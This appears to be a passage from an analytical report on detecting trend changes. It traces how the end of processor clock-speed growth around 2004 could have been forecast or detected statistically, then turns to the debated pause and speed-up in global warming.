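Thresholds were originally around 800 millivolts, and leakage was small enough to ignore. Halving the threshold to 400 millivolts multiplies leakage by about 10,000. Engineers could do this once, but not repeatedly. When they stopped lowering the threshold, they had to stop lowering the supply voltage too, because a gate's speed depends on the difference between the two. Further shrinking then follows the constant-voltage column of the table, in which power per unit area doubles every generation.

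Dennard and colleagues had pointed this out in the original paper, writing that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They considered lowering the temperature by κ as well, but found that this would upset the other scaling relations. For κ = 5 it would also have meant running the chip at about −210 °C. Their main concern was memory chips, which lose their stored charge through leakage. Because the transistors they started from had thresholds near 2 volts, processors could keep shrinking for decades.

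They also found that shrinking a wire does not make it faster. A wire with all its dimensions divided by κ has κ times the resistance and 1/κ of the capacitance, so its response time is unchanged. Since gates speed up by a factor of κ, each wire becomes slower relative to the gates it connects.

### Two sources of faster clocks

Dennard scaling alone would have raised clock speed by about 43% per generation, but Borkar found that Intel's processors had doubled theirs. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, split the doubling into a factor of 1.4 from smaller transistors and another 1.4 from doing less work in each clock cycle.

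Engineers measure the work per cycle in FO4 delays. One FO4 is the time an inverter, a simple logic gate, takes to drive four copies of itself. This delay shrinks along with the transistors, so the number of FO4 delays in a clock period shows how much logic designers have put into each cycle, whatever the technology. *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4* (Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues, 2002) applied this measure to seven generations of Intel processors.

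| | 1990 | 2002 | Contribution to clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 1,000 nm | 130 nm | 8× |
| Work per cycle | 84 FO4 | 12 FO4 | 7× |
| Clock speed | 33 MHz | 2 GHz | 60× |

Better transistors and less work per cycle each accounted for about half of the growth in clock speed, measured on a log scale. If designers could no longer reduce the work per cycle, growth would fall from about 41% a year to about 19%, even if transistors kept improving at the same rate.

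Designers reduced the work per cycle by pipelining, which divides each instruction's processing into more, shorter stages, like an assembly line. Several things limit how short a stage can usefully be. The latches between stages and small errors in clock timing take up about 1.8 FO4 per stage, however little work the stage does. That is 15% of a 12 FO4 cycle but 30% of a 6 FO4 cycle. Many instructions also need the result of the one before. To run two dependent additions in consecutive cycles, the processor must finish an addition in one cycle, and the fastest 64-bit adder took 5.5 FO4. Processors also predict which instructions will come next, and a wrong prediction wastes more cycles in a longer pipeline.

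Hrishikesh and colleagues simulated a modern processor, varying the length of its pipeline stages. Performance on ordinary integer programs peaked at a clock period of 7.8 FO4, made up of 6 for useful work and 1.8 for overhead. Shorter periods made programs slower, and the last reductions before the peak brought little benefit. In a simpler version of the processor, cutting the useful work per stage from 10 to 6 FO4 made the clock 50% faster but improved performance by only about 9%.

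This floor lets us estimate the date of the bend. Work per cycle had fallen sevenfold in twelve years, or about 15% a year. At that rate, it would have fallen from 12 FO4 in 2002 to 7.8 in a little under three years, by late 2004 or 2005. Anyone with the chart could have calculated this two years before the plateau, without waiting for a data point to fall below the trend.

However, the engineers disagreed about the minimum clock period. Kahng, who chaired the design group of the industry's roadmap, thought that nobody could generate a clock with a period below 6 to 8 FO4, and put the practical limit for a processor core at 14 to 16. *Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance* also accounts for power consumption, and finds that the best period is around 18 FO4. The newest chips of 2002 already had periods shorter than both Kahng's practical limit and the 18 FO4 optimum, which would have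 required clocks a third slower.

There was also some doubt about how much each source had contributed. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) attributed a factor of 13 over the previous decade to manufacturing technology and only 4 to chip design. Transistor dimensions had shrunk 5.6-fold in that time, so his factor of 13 must include more than shrinking. If he was right, designers had used up less of the available reduction in work per cycle and were further from the floor.

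### Warnings about power

In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power*, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi (1995) published guidelines for the next ten years of chip technology. They discussed the threshold voltage's failure to scale and the current that would tunnel through ever thinner insulating layers, but expected both problems to remain manageable until 2004. Because the guidelines extended only to about 2004, this shows mainly that they expected no trouble before then, not that they correctly predicted when it would start.

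Borkar, who directed Intel's circuit research, gave a more direct warning in 1999. He assumed that in each generation clock speed would double, voltage would fall by 30%, chips would grow by 25% and their capacitance per unit of area would rise by about a third. Under the CV²f formula, these trends together would raise a chip's power by about 60% per generation. He projected that power would rise from 100 watts in 1999 to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or to roughly 10,000 watts if voltage stopped falling. Chips already dissipated more power per unit of area than the heating coil of a kitchen hot plate.

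These figures left out leakage. Borkar expected leakage power to grow about fivefold per generation, while switching power would stay constant under ideal scaling. At that rate, leakage that starts at 1% of switching power reaches 5% after one generation, 25% after two and 125% after three. A chart of total power would show almost nothing unusual until one or two generations before leakage exceeded switching power.

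Gelsinger, an Intel executive, made a similar argument about total power to the industry's main circuit conference in February 2001. He extended the trends to 2008 and called the resulting power "prohibitively large for any practical application". He also cited his colleague Fred Pollack's observation that a new processor design offered about 1.4 times the performance of the previous one but took up twice the area. Gelsinger recommended putting several processors on one chip, among other changes. He ended the same paper by predicting that processors would run at 20 to 30 GHz in 2010.

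The warning and the forecast can be reconciled because Borkar and Gelsinger had shown that several trends could not all continue, but not which of them would bend. A designer with a fixed power budget can make the chip smaller, lower the voltage or slow the clock. Borkar proposed restricting chips to about 15 millimetres across, which would hold power near 100 watts, and continuing to lower the voltage. Under his plan, clock speed could keep rising, but only if voltages kept falling, and that was the first trend to falter. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reported in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130 nm generation, and that in the fastest processors the slowdown began a generation earlier. Supply voltage was therefore a leading indicator, because its decline began to slow while clock speed was still rising quickly.

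### Warnings about wires and manufacturing

Wire delays were another reason for pessimism. In *Clock Rate versus IPC* (2000), Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues modelled how processors would perform as feature sizes shrank from 250 to 35 nm. The delay along a 5 mm wire would rise from 170 to 390 picoseconds, while one FO4, a standard measure of gate delay, would fall from 90 to 12.6 picoseconds. Relative to gate delay, the wire would become about sixteen times slower. At 35 nm, with a clock period of 8 FO4, a signal could reach less than 0.4% of the chip in one cycle.

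Agarwal and colleagues concluded that clock speed growth must soon fall from 50% a year to between 12% and 17%, a reduction of about two-thirds in the log-scale slope. They also thought the clock speeds in the industry's roadmap "highly unlikely", because these required clock periods below 6 FO4. Of all the warnings, this was the most explicit forecast of a bend in clock speed itself. It was still too optimistic, because it assumed that clocks would continue to speed up in line with shrinking transistors and did not allow for the limit on power that would soon prevent even this.

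The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared forecast and target document, marked in red any table entry for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet. The 1999 edition warned that a "Red Brick Wall" of these entries could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition, to which more than 800 people contributed, moved the date up to as early as 2003.

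The roadmap's planned threshold voltages show how serious the difficulty was. In Kahng's summary of the 2001 edition, the threshold for high-performance transistors falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, and leakage per micrometre of transistor width rises a thousandfold. Kahng also stated that clock speed could not keep doubling every generation.

But the Red Brick Wall was a poor signal of a bend in clock speed. It combined dozens of manufacturing problems, most of them about making transistors smaller at all, and engineers later solved many of them. In 2007, for example, Intel introduced a new insulating material that reduced tunnelling. Kahng's slides also define a red brick as something that "REQUIRES billions of dollars in R&D investment", and the industry was used to investing on that scale.

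### Why informed people expected another escape

Power had already threatened progress in the 1980s. Processors then used nMOS circuits, which draw current even while a gate is holding its value, and a chip's power consumption rose from about one watt to more than ten. Designers switched to CMOS circuits, which use significant power only when a gate changes its output. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that this cut a processor's power about tenfold, while the National Research Council puts the saving at more than thirtyfold. The industry had made a similar move before, when it replaced bipolar transistors, which were faster but used more power, with nMOS.

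The switch to CMOS saved so much power that designers could keep the supply voltage at 5 volts for four generations. When power became a concern again in the mid-1990s, they could still lower the voltage, as Dennard had proposed. Reducing it from 5 volts to about 1.3 by the 130 nm generation cut the energy of each switching operation about fifteenfold, on top of the savings from smaller capacitance.

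Gelsinger notes that clock speed had also flattened in the mid-1980s, then picked up again with CMOS and almost doubled every two years during the 1990s. An analyst who reported a slowdown in 1987 would have read the data correctly but failed to predict the next fifteen years. Gelsinger made a similar error in 1989, when he and his colleagues at Intel used twenty years of trend data to predict that processors would run at just over 250 MHz in 2000. Intel was selling 1 GHz chips by then. He described the 1989 forecast as seemingly bold at the time but far too low, which may explain why he ended his 2001 warning with another bold forecast.

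Estimates of physical limits had a poor record too. The National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, which draws on work from 1995, put the minimum channel length of a standard transistor at about 100 nm. The estimate assumed an insulating layer 3 nm thick and a uniform concentration of impurities in the silicon. The 2001 roadmap listed processors with 65 nm gates and an insulating layer of 2.2 nm. The physics behind the estimate may have been sound, but engineers had changed the design it assumed.

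There were nevertheless good reasons to think that this time was different. CMOS dated from 1963, so it had been available for two decades when the industry needed to replace nMOS. But Jan Rabaey had already written in the 1995 edition of his textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* that no new technology seemed likely to replace CMOS soon. In the 2006 presentation *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, wrote "We've been bailed out by technology in the past", and added that scaling no longer did so.

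The earlier escapes had also hidden how far designers had departed from Dennard's rule. Under that rule, power per unit of area should have stayed constant, but Horowitz and colleagues estimate that it rose thirtyfold between the mid-1980s and 2005, mostly because designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved. This growth took a long time to cause trouble because the first CMOS processors used so little power. If power rises 60% per generation, processors that start at 1 watt take nine or ten generations, or about twenty years, to reach 100 watts.

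Stanford professor Mark Horowitz told the same circuit conference in 2014 that the industry had hit a power limit of around 100 watts in desktop computers and servers in the mid-2000s (Lipsky, 2014, *ISSCC Keynote*). The National Research Council puts the physical limit for air cooling at about 130 watts. Borkar's projection started at 100 watts in 1999 and would have passed that limit within about a year. A forecaster who relied on the power trend alone would therefore have predicted the bend several years too early.

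## Clock speed: the forecasts, the products and what a test would have shown

While some engineers warned about power and wires, the chip industry published an official forecast of clock speeds in its shared roadmap, the ITRS. The industry raised that forecast until shortly before clock speeds stopped growing, repeated it in 2005, and cut it only in 2007. Between the middle and the end of 2004, an analyst who knew nothing about transistors could have reported the change by keeping a list of the chips on sale and running a standard test on it.

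### The roadmap's clock speeds

ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, from the roadmap's 2000 update, reprints the 1999 edition's figures. The later forecasts come from the 2001, 2005 and 2007 editions of ITRS's *Executive Summary*. The last column gives the highest clock speed Intel had reached in a PC processor by the end of each year. All figures are in GHz.

| Forecast for | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Intel's record |
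|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.77 | 1.68 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.10 | 2.32 | – | – | 3.06 |
| 2003 | 2.49 | 3.09 | – | – | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 2.95 | 3.99 | – | – | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 3.50 | 5.17 | 5.20 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | – | 6.74 | 9.29 | 4.70 | 3.8 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.88 | 3.8 |

The clock-speed forecast for 2005 rose by almost half between the 1999 and 2001 editions of the roadmap, probably in two steps. *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (Robertson, 2001), a trade report from July 2001, gives forecasts of 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 4.15 GHz for 2005 and attributes them to the 1999 roadmap. These figures match the 1999 edition's forecasts moved one year earlier, so they more likely come from the 2000 update, which brought the whole schedule forward.

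The 2001 forecast looked good for several years. Intel's chips were a third faster than forecast at the end of 2002, and only 5% slower than forecast at the end of 2004. A year later the shortfall was 27%. Anyone comparing products with the forecast would have had no reason to worry until 2005.

The 2001 edition forecast a bend, with clock speeds growing by about 32% a year until 2005 and about 17% a year afterwards. It had the direction right and was only a few years out on the date, but it underestimated the slowdown, because growth fell to zero. The 2003 edition moved the bend to 2007, with growth of about a third a year before then and 17% afterwards. The 2005 edition repeated the forecasts of 5.20 GHz for 2005 and 9.29 GHz for 2007, although Intel's record clock speed had not risen for a year when the edition came out.

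The 2001 edition assumed that the clock period would not fall below 16 FO4 delays. In 2003 the design group lowered this limit to 12, a change that ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) attributes to advances in circuits and architecture. The shorter period makes the clock a third faster, which explains most of the 38% rise in the forecast for 2007. The group had worked out how short designers could make a cycle, but by then the limit on clock speed was how much heat a chip could give off.

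The roadmap did account for power. Its 2001 edition limits the power of a high-performance chip, but that limit rises from 130 watts in 2001 to 288 watts in 2016. In 2005, the design group listed cooling among the reasons clock speed would stop doubling with every generation. It also calculated that processors built in the usual way would exceed the power limits of their packages almost fourfold by 2020, yet the clock forecast still rose as fast as transistor speed.

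The clock forecast did not include an explicit power cap, of about 200 watts, until the 2007 edition. That edition cut the forecast's long-run growth from 17% to 8% a year, while still projecting that transistors would speed up by 17% a year. A footnote attributes the cut to the power limit and to "recent on-chip frequency slowing trends", so the revision was partly a response to the data. By the 2011 edition, the forecast growth rate had fallen to about 4%, though the method of measuring clock speed had also changed.

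The comparison with Intel's chips is not exact. The forecasts are for the "local" clock, the fastest one on the chip, and the 1999 edition had a separate row for a clock that spans the whole chip, with a forecast of only 2.0 GHz for 2005. Some server chips also ran faster than PC chips. IBM's POWER6 reached 4.7 GHz in 2007, matching one of the roadmap's figures for that year. Even allowing for both points, the 2005 edition's forecasts of 9.29 GHz for 2007 and 73 GHz for 2020 were far too high.

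### Predictions or targets

The roadmap's purpose was to tell the makers of materials and equipment what the industry would need, so its figures may never have been predictions. The introduction to the 2001 edition supports both readings, describing the roadmap as the industry's "best current estimate" of its research needs but also as written "in the spirit of a challenge". It warns that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as certain to come true. It adds that the overall tables, which include the clock forecast, provide a "top-down business incentive" to offset the technical groups' tendency to become conservative.

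In 2002, Kahng, who chaired the design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's built-in tensions. One of his charts shows that if smaller transistors were the only source of faster clocks, clock speed would double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. The official figures were much higher because they assumed that designers would find other improvements, many of them not yet invented.

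Sebastian Nickel, who examined the roadmap's record for a research project, asked several industry insiders whether the editions before the 2007 revisions had failed to foresee the end of faster clocks or had kept to ambitious targets until failure was inevitable. Most replies dealt with the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard, whose 1974 scaling rule had guided the industry, addressed the question, and he declined to say how much had been wishful thinking. He added that it had often been "a losing game" to bet against Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts.

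Dennard's remark suggests why a roadmap committee would keep to the old trend until the evidence against it was overwhelming. Suppliers waste some research money if the target is too high, but a target that is too low may leave the industry without the equipment it needs to keep up, and so help cause the predicted slowdown.

Targets cannot be the whole explanation, because people with no such role made similar forecasts. *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran at slightly above 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years, which is what a doubling every three years would give. Intel was still talking about 10 GHz processors in 2002.

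For someone trying to detect a bend, the figures were a poor guide whether they were targets or predictions. The forecast for 2005 rose just before the plateau, so a rising official forecast was no evidence that the trend would continue.

### What Intel sold and cancelled

Intel's announcements changed quickly during 2004.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2002 | Intel launches a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4 |
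| June 2003 | The fastest Pentium 4 reaches 3.2 GHz |
| February 2004 | Intel launches a Pentium 4 with smaller, 90 nm transistors; the fastest version runs at 3.4 GHz |
| May 2004 | Intel cancels Tejas, the planned successor to that chip |
| July 2004 | Intel postpones a 4 GHz Pentium 4 from late 2004 to early 2005 |
| October 2004 | Intel abandons the 4 GHz Pentium 4 |
| November 2004 | Intel launches a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4, its fastest for years to come |
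| April 2005 | Intel and AMD announce PC and server chips with two processor cores |
| July 2006 | Intel launches the Core 2 family at speeds up to 2.93 GHz |

The February 2004 launch brought only a modest rise in clock speed, but the new chips' power ratings were more informative. Moving a design to smaller transistors normally saves power. When Intel moved the Pentium 4 from 180 to 130 nm in early 2002, the rated power of a 2 GHz chip fell from about 75 watts to a little over 50. The move from 130 to 90 nm raised the rating of a 3.4 GHz chip from 89 to 103 watts. Leakage was partly responsible, but Intel had also lengthened the pipeline and more than doubled the number of transistors. Even so, an outsider could see from a data sheet that smaller transistors no longer made room for a faster clock.

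Designers could use more transistors without a faster clock by putting several cores on a chip. The 2005 *System Drivers* chapter of the ITRS gives the example of two cores that each run at half the speed and half the voltage of a single core. Together they can do as much work as the single core with a quarter of the power, as long as software can divide the work between them. In practice designers could no longer halve the voltage, so they saved less power.

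*Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005), a blog post from the week of the dual-core announcements, reported that both companies regarded clock speed as "a played-out tune" and that the number of transistors was still rising every year. By then, an attentive reader of the trade press could see without statistics that the clock-speed trend had ended.

### Replaying the tests

The following calculation is original to this report. It uses Intel's launch dates for PC processors, starting with the 66 MHz Pentium in March 1993, and takes the highest clock speed on sale at the end of each quarter. It leaves out a 1.13 GHz Pentium III that Intel recalled within weeks.

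A straight line fitted to the logarithms of clock speed from 1993 to 2001 gives growth of 49% a year. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.144, so a typical point is about 14% off the line. The noise in neighbouring quarters has a correlation of about 0.5, partly because the record stays the same until Intel launches a faster chip. The standard deviation and correlation are close to those in the earlier invented example.

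The analyst extends this line past 2001 and runs a CUSUM test, which keeps a running total of shortfalls, with the same allowance of 0.5 and threshold of 3.5 as before. Throughout 2002 the chips' clock speeds were above the line, so the total stayed at zero.

| Quarter | Fastest chip (GHz) | Old trend (GHz) | Deviation (standard deviations) | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 Q4 | 3.06 | 2.63 | +1.1 | 0 |
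| 2003 Q1 | 3.06 | 2.90 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2003 Q2 | 3.20 | 3.21 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2003 Q3 | 3.20 | 3.54 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2003 Q4 | 3.20 | 3.92 | −1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2004 Q1 | 3.40 | 4.33 | −1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2004 Q2 | 3.60 | 4.78 | −2.0 | **3.7** |
| 2004 Q3 | 3.60 | 5.28 | −2.7 | 5.9 |
| 2004 Q4 | 3.80 | 5.84 | −3.0 | 8.4 |

The alarm comes in the second quarter of 2004. With independent noise, this threshold would give one false alarm in 50 years, but a correlation of 0.5 raises that to about one in 10 years. Raising the threshold to roughly 7.6 should restore the intended rate, and delays the alarm to the fourth quarter of 2004.

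With hindsight, growth slowed in two steps, from about 50% a year to 11% after November 2002 and then to zero after November 2004. The test therefore took between one and a half and two years to detect the first step. The delay formula for a known line and date predicts 1.2 years without correlation and 1.7 years with it. The actual delay was longer because the fastest chip was 16% above the trend when the slowdown began, so growth had to lag for two quarters before there was any shortfall to add up.

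A test that estimates both slopes gives similar dates. It fits two joined lines to all the data since 1993 and searches for the best place to join them. From the second quarter of 2004, the estimated slowdown is more than three standard errors. If the analyst allows for the correlation, the slowdown becomes significant around the end of that year.

### How the choice of old line changes the date

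An analyst also has to decide which years represent the old trend. This choice changes the date of the alarm by more than two years, even with the same chips and threshold.

| Years used for the old line | Growth per year | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | 45% | 2005 Q2 |
| 1993–2001 | 49% | 2004 Q2 |
| 1998–2001 | 66% | 2003 Q1 |

In the last row, the alarm comes only one quarter after growth slowed, but the analyst would have been partly lucky. The running total had already reached 3.0 by the end of 2002, a year in which clock speed rose by 53%, slightly faster than its long-run average. Most of the apparent evidence for a slowdown therefore showed only that the line from 1998 to 2001 had been too steep.

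That line was steep because clock speed had recently started growing faster. If the analyst had searched for a bend at the end of 2001, the best-fitting joined lines would have met in early 1999, with growth rising from 42% to 72% a year. This change is 5.9 standard errors from zero, or about 3.4 after allowing for correlation, so the test would have shown a speed-up. It would still have shown one at the end of 2002, just before growth collapsed.

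The speed-up was real, and part of it came from the Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, whose pipeline had about twice as many stages as the Pentium III's. Designers were shortening each step of work faster than before, which brought them closer to the limit on how short a step could be. The chart alone would have made a forecaster more optimistic, even though the falling work per cycle was a reason to worry.

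The same data also come close to triggering a false alarm in early 1997. Intel's fastest PC chip stayed at 200 MHz from November 1995 until May 1997. Measured against the line fitted to 1993–1995, the CUSUM would have climbed to 2.6 in early 1997, then fallen when the Pentium II arrived at 300 MHz. The threshold of 3.5 avoids this false alarm. A threshold of 2.2 would have triggered it, and would have brought the 2004 alarm forward by only one quarter.

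### How the choice of series changes the date

Peak clock speed is only one way to measure progress. *CPU clock speed*, a web page that tracks several processor designs, uses the last chip made with each generation of transistors, because by then designers are more likely to have got everything they could out of that generation. The following series applies this rule to Intel's mainstream PC chips.

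| Transistor generation | Clock speed of final chip | Gain over previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 300 MHz | – |
| 250 nm | 600 MHz | 2.0× |
| 180 nm | 2.0 GHz | 3.3× |
| 130 nm | 3.4 GHz | 1.7× |
| 90 nm | 3.8 GHz | 1.1× |

The series removes the noise from minor launches, and the bend is easy to see. However, nobody knows which chip is the last of its generation until the next generation replaces it. Intel's first 65 nm processors arrived in January 2006, so the 1.1× in the last row would have been confirmed more than a year after the CUSUM alarm. Five points are also too few for a useful test.

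The average clock speed of the chips people buy would have bent later than the peak speed. If the typical buyer gets the peak speed of a year earlier, the average series is the peak series shifted one year later, and every alarm also comes a year later. Averaging over many chips reduces the noise, which somewhat shortens the delay in detecting the bend, but halving the noise in this example would save only about five months.

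The trend in benchmark speed, the rate at which a processor completes a standard set of programs, bent less sharply than the trend in clock speed because designers could still get more work out of each clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts the growth of single-processor performance at 52% a year until 2003 and about 23% a year from then until 2011. Assuming benchmark scores were as noisy as peak clock speeds, the delay formula gives about 1.5 years to detect this bend without correlation and 2.1 years with it. An analyst using benchmarks would probably have had to wait until 2005.

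When Intel switched to Core 2 in 2006, clock speed fell but benchmark scores rose. The fastest Core 2 that year ran at 2.93 GHz, 23% below the Pentium 4's record of 3.8 GHz, yet it was considerably faster on most programs. An analyst who tracked only the clock speed of Intel's newest design would have reported a collapse.

Transistor counts showed no downward bend in the years when clock speed stopped rising. Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, gives 42 million transistors per chip for 2001 and 1.7 billion for 2005. That comparison exaggerates the growth, because the first figure matches a PC chip and the second a large server chip with a lot of built-in memory. Within Intel's PC line, the count rose from 42 million in the first Pentium 4 to 291 million in the Core 2 Duo of 2006, or about 40% a year. Someone who defined the trend as Moore's law would have been correct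 to report that it was continuing.

### Which warning came first

The table compares the timing of the warnings with the slowdown that followed the November 2002 launch and with Intel's last record in November 2004. The CUSUM rows use the line fitted to 1993–2001.

| Warning | Date | Relative to the slowdown | Relative to the last record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar's projection of chip power | 1999 | 3 years before | 5 years before |
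| Forecast of slower clock growth by Agarwal and colleagues | 2000 | 2 years before | 4 years before |
| Estimate of the shortest useful clock period by Hrishikesh and colleagues | 2002 | 6 months before | 2.5 years before |
| Smaller transistors raise power draw | February 2004 | 15 months after | 9 months before |
| Tejas cancellation | May 2004 | 18 months after | 6 months before |
| CUSUM alarm, standard threshold | End of June 2004 | 19 months after | 5 months before |
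| 4 GHz chip abandoned | October 2004 | 23 months after | 1 month before |
| CUSUM alarm, allowing for correlation | End of 2004 | 25 months after | 1 month after |
| Roadmap cuts long-run growth to 8% | 2007 | 5 years after | 3 years after |

Only the physical arguments came before the slowdown. They were the hardest to turn into a date, and the power trend alone gave a date several years too early. The estimate of the shortest useful clock period came closest, because it described a specific source of growth that was about to run out. But even that estimate implied that growth would slow, not stop.

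Rising power draw and the Tejas cancellation would have signaled the slowdown only one to four months before the first CUSUM alarm. They were more useful for explaining the shortfall. In mid-2004, a statistician could not have ruled out a temporary setback like the one in 1996 and early 1997. The cancellation made that much less likely, because Intel was abandoning the next chip in the series and moving its designers to multi-core chips.

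A single setback at one company is weaker evidence. In August 2000, Intel recalled its 1.13 GHz Pentium III because it could not run some software reliably. Three months later, Intel was selling a 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, so the recall did not mark a ceiling just above 1 GHz, though it might have looked like one. Intel had a new design ready in 2000 to replace the one that had reached its limit, but in 2004 it had cancelled the next replacement.

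## Global temperature: a supposed pause and a disputed speed-up

Clock speed stopped rising so abruptly that the bend was obvious within a year or two. Any change in the pace of global warming is much smaller relative to the noise, and researchers still disagree about whether the pace has changed since the 1970s. From about 1970 the Earth's average surface temperature rose by a little under 0.2 °C per decade. This trend is straight on an ordinary axis rather than a logarithmic one, but the same tests for a change of slope apply. Single years are typically about 0.1 °C above or below the trend line, which is equal to about five years of warming. Much of this noise comes from El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and temporarily raises the global average.

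Researchers have reported two bends in the global temperature trend, a slowdown after 1998 and a speed-up since about 2014. They mostly use five temperature records: NASA's GISTEMP, HadCRUT from the UK's Met Office and the University of East Anglia, ERA5 from the EU's Copernicus service, and those of the US agency NOAA and the research group Berkeley Earth.

### The pause after 1998

A strong El Niño made 1998 exceptionally hot, and in the following years people speculated that warming had slowed or stopped. Climate scientists took up the idea of a "pause" or "hiatus", and Risbey (2018) reports more than two hundred articles discussing it. Several studies looked for causes, such as cooler water in the Pacific. But Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, pointed out that few researchers had tested whether the trend had changed.

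Most accounts began the pause in 1998 or 2001, both particularly warm years. A hot first year pulls down the slope of a fitted line. If the first of n yearly points lies h degrees too high, the slope falls by 6h/(n(n + 1)) degrees a year. A first year that is 0.2 °C too warm takes 0.11 °C per decade off a ten-year trend, which is two-thirds of the long-run rate of 0.16 °C. It takes only 0.04 °C per decade off a 17-year trend. A pause that starts in a hot year tends to fade as data accumulate, even if the underlying rate of warming stays the same.

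Cahill and colleagues fitted joined straight lines to four temperature records that ran to 2014, estimating the number of bends and their dates from the data. The best fit had three bends, in about 1912, 1940 and 1970. Attempts to fit a fourth failed, and forcing one in 1998 or 2001 barely changed the lines.

Cahill and colleagues checked whether they had enough data to detect a real halt by simulating 100 versions of 1998–2014 in which warming had stopped completely. Their method found the bend in 92% of them, so it would probably have detected a true halt. It might have missed a milder slowdown, because if warming had dropped to half its earlier rate in 1998, the change would have been less than two standard errors by 2014.

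### A start date chosen after looking

The claim of a slowdown had some support in the data. In 2016, Fyfe and colleagues reported that warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2000. Such a low trend would have been surprising in a 14-year period picked at random, but researchers had singled out this period because its trend was low.

To measure how much this matters, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017), in *Global temperature evolution*, simulated 10,000 temperature series in which the old trend and noise continued. They then counted how many contained at least one period of the same length with a trend as low as the observed one. Trends in the table are in °C per decade.

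| Record | Supposed slowdown | Trend before | Trend during | Chance for one random period | Chance of at least one such period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT | 2001–2014 | 0.17 | 0.03 | under 2% | 31% |
| GISTEMP | 2001–2014 | 0.17 | 0.07 | under 10% | 73% |
| HadCRUT | 2000–2012 | 0.18 | 0.06 | – | 65% |
| GISTEMP | 2000–2012 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 96% |

The years 1972 to 2014 contain thirty overlapping 14-year periods, and noise could produce a flat stretch in any of them. In the last row of the table, such a slow period is so likely that its absence would have been surprising. The probabilities in the table are probably too low, because the simulations treated the length of the period as fixed, when researchers had also chosen the length after looking at the data.

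Many charts of the pause also used two separate lines with a jump between them. The jump made the second line look flatter, but few analysts counted it as an extra fitted parameter. A Chow test, which does count it, gave p-values for a break in 2001 of 0.06 in HadCRUT and 0.30 in NOAA's record, without correction for the choice of date. With joined lines, the evidence for a break did not reach 80% confidence in any record. Joined lines are also more physically plausible, because the oceans store too much heat for the underlying temperature to jump.

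The measured trend also depended on the choice of record. The version of HadCRUT in use at the time left out parts of the Arctic, which was warming two to three times as fast as the rest of the planet, so HadCRUT's trend after 2001 was less than half of GISTEMP's.

Then 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new heat record in most datasets, and journalists began asking whether warming had sped up. Rahmstorf and colleagues ran the same analysis and found no upward bend either. They added that future data might show that warming had accelerated around 2014.

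### How large a speed-up would have to be

The question returned after 2023, then the hottest year on record. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) fitted line segments to four yearly records ending in 2023, using the BIC penalty to choose the number of bends and allowing for correlation between one year's noise and the next. With joined segments, each record had one bend, between 1967 and 1973. When they ignored the correlation and let the line jump between segments, they also found spurious breaks in 2000 and 2012.

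In the HadCRUT record from 1970 onward, the strongest candidate for a bend was 2012, with warming of 0.19 °C per decade before it and 0.29 °C per decade after it. The rate rose by 53%, but the difference was only 1.53 standard errors. The threshold was 2.01 standard errors for a date fixed in advance and 3.11 for a date found by searching. To pass the higher threshold, warming after 2012 would have had to reach 0.39 °C per decade, slightly more than double the earlier rate.

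Beaulieu and colleagues repeated this calculation for other start dates and for records that run further into the future. The table shows the smallest increase in the warming rate that their test would detect.

| Speed-up begins | Data to 2024 | Data to 2030 | Data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 2010 | 84% | 58% | 39% |
| 2015 | 133% | – | – |

Waiting helps much less with a speed-up that began in 1990, because the twenty years before it are too few to estimate the old slope precisely. A speed-up of about 35% that began around 2010 would not be detectable until about 2035. The failure to detect a speed-up so far is therefore weak evidence against one, since the rate of warming could have risen by 50% without the test detecting it.

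The test also provides little information about single years. In all four records, the 2023 temperature was above the 99th percentile of the values expected under the old trend, so the year was a clear outlier even though the slope had not measurably changed.

### Removing known sources of noise

Beaulieu and colleagues noted that including El Niño in the model would allow earlier detection. Two researchers who had argued against the pause did this in March 2026. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimated the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun's output, and subtracted them from all five records:

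1. They drew a smooth curve through the temperatures, with each point on the curve based on about 20 years of data.
2. They compared the deviations from this curve with a Pacific temperature index, a measure of volcanic particles in the atmosphere and the number of sunspots, allowing each to act with a delay of some months.
3. They subtracted the estimated effects from the temperatures and drew a new smooth curve through the result.
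4. They repeated the process four times, until the estimates settled.

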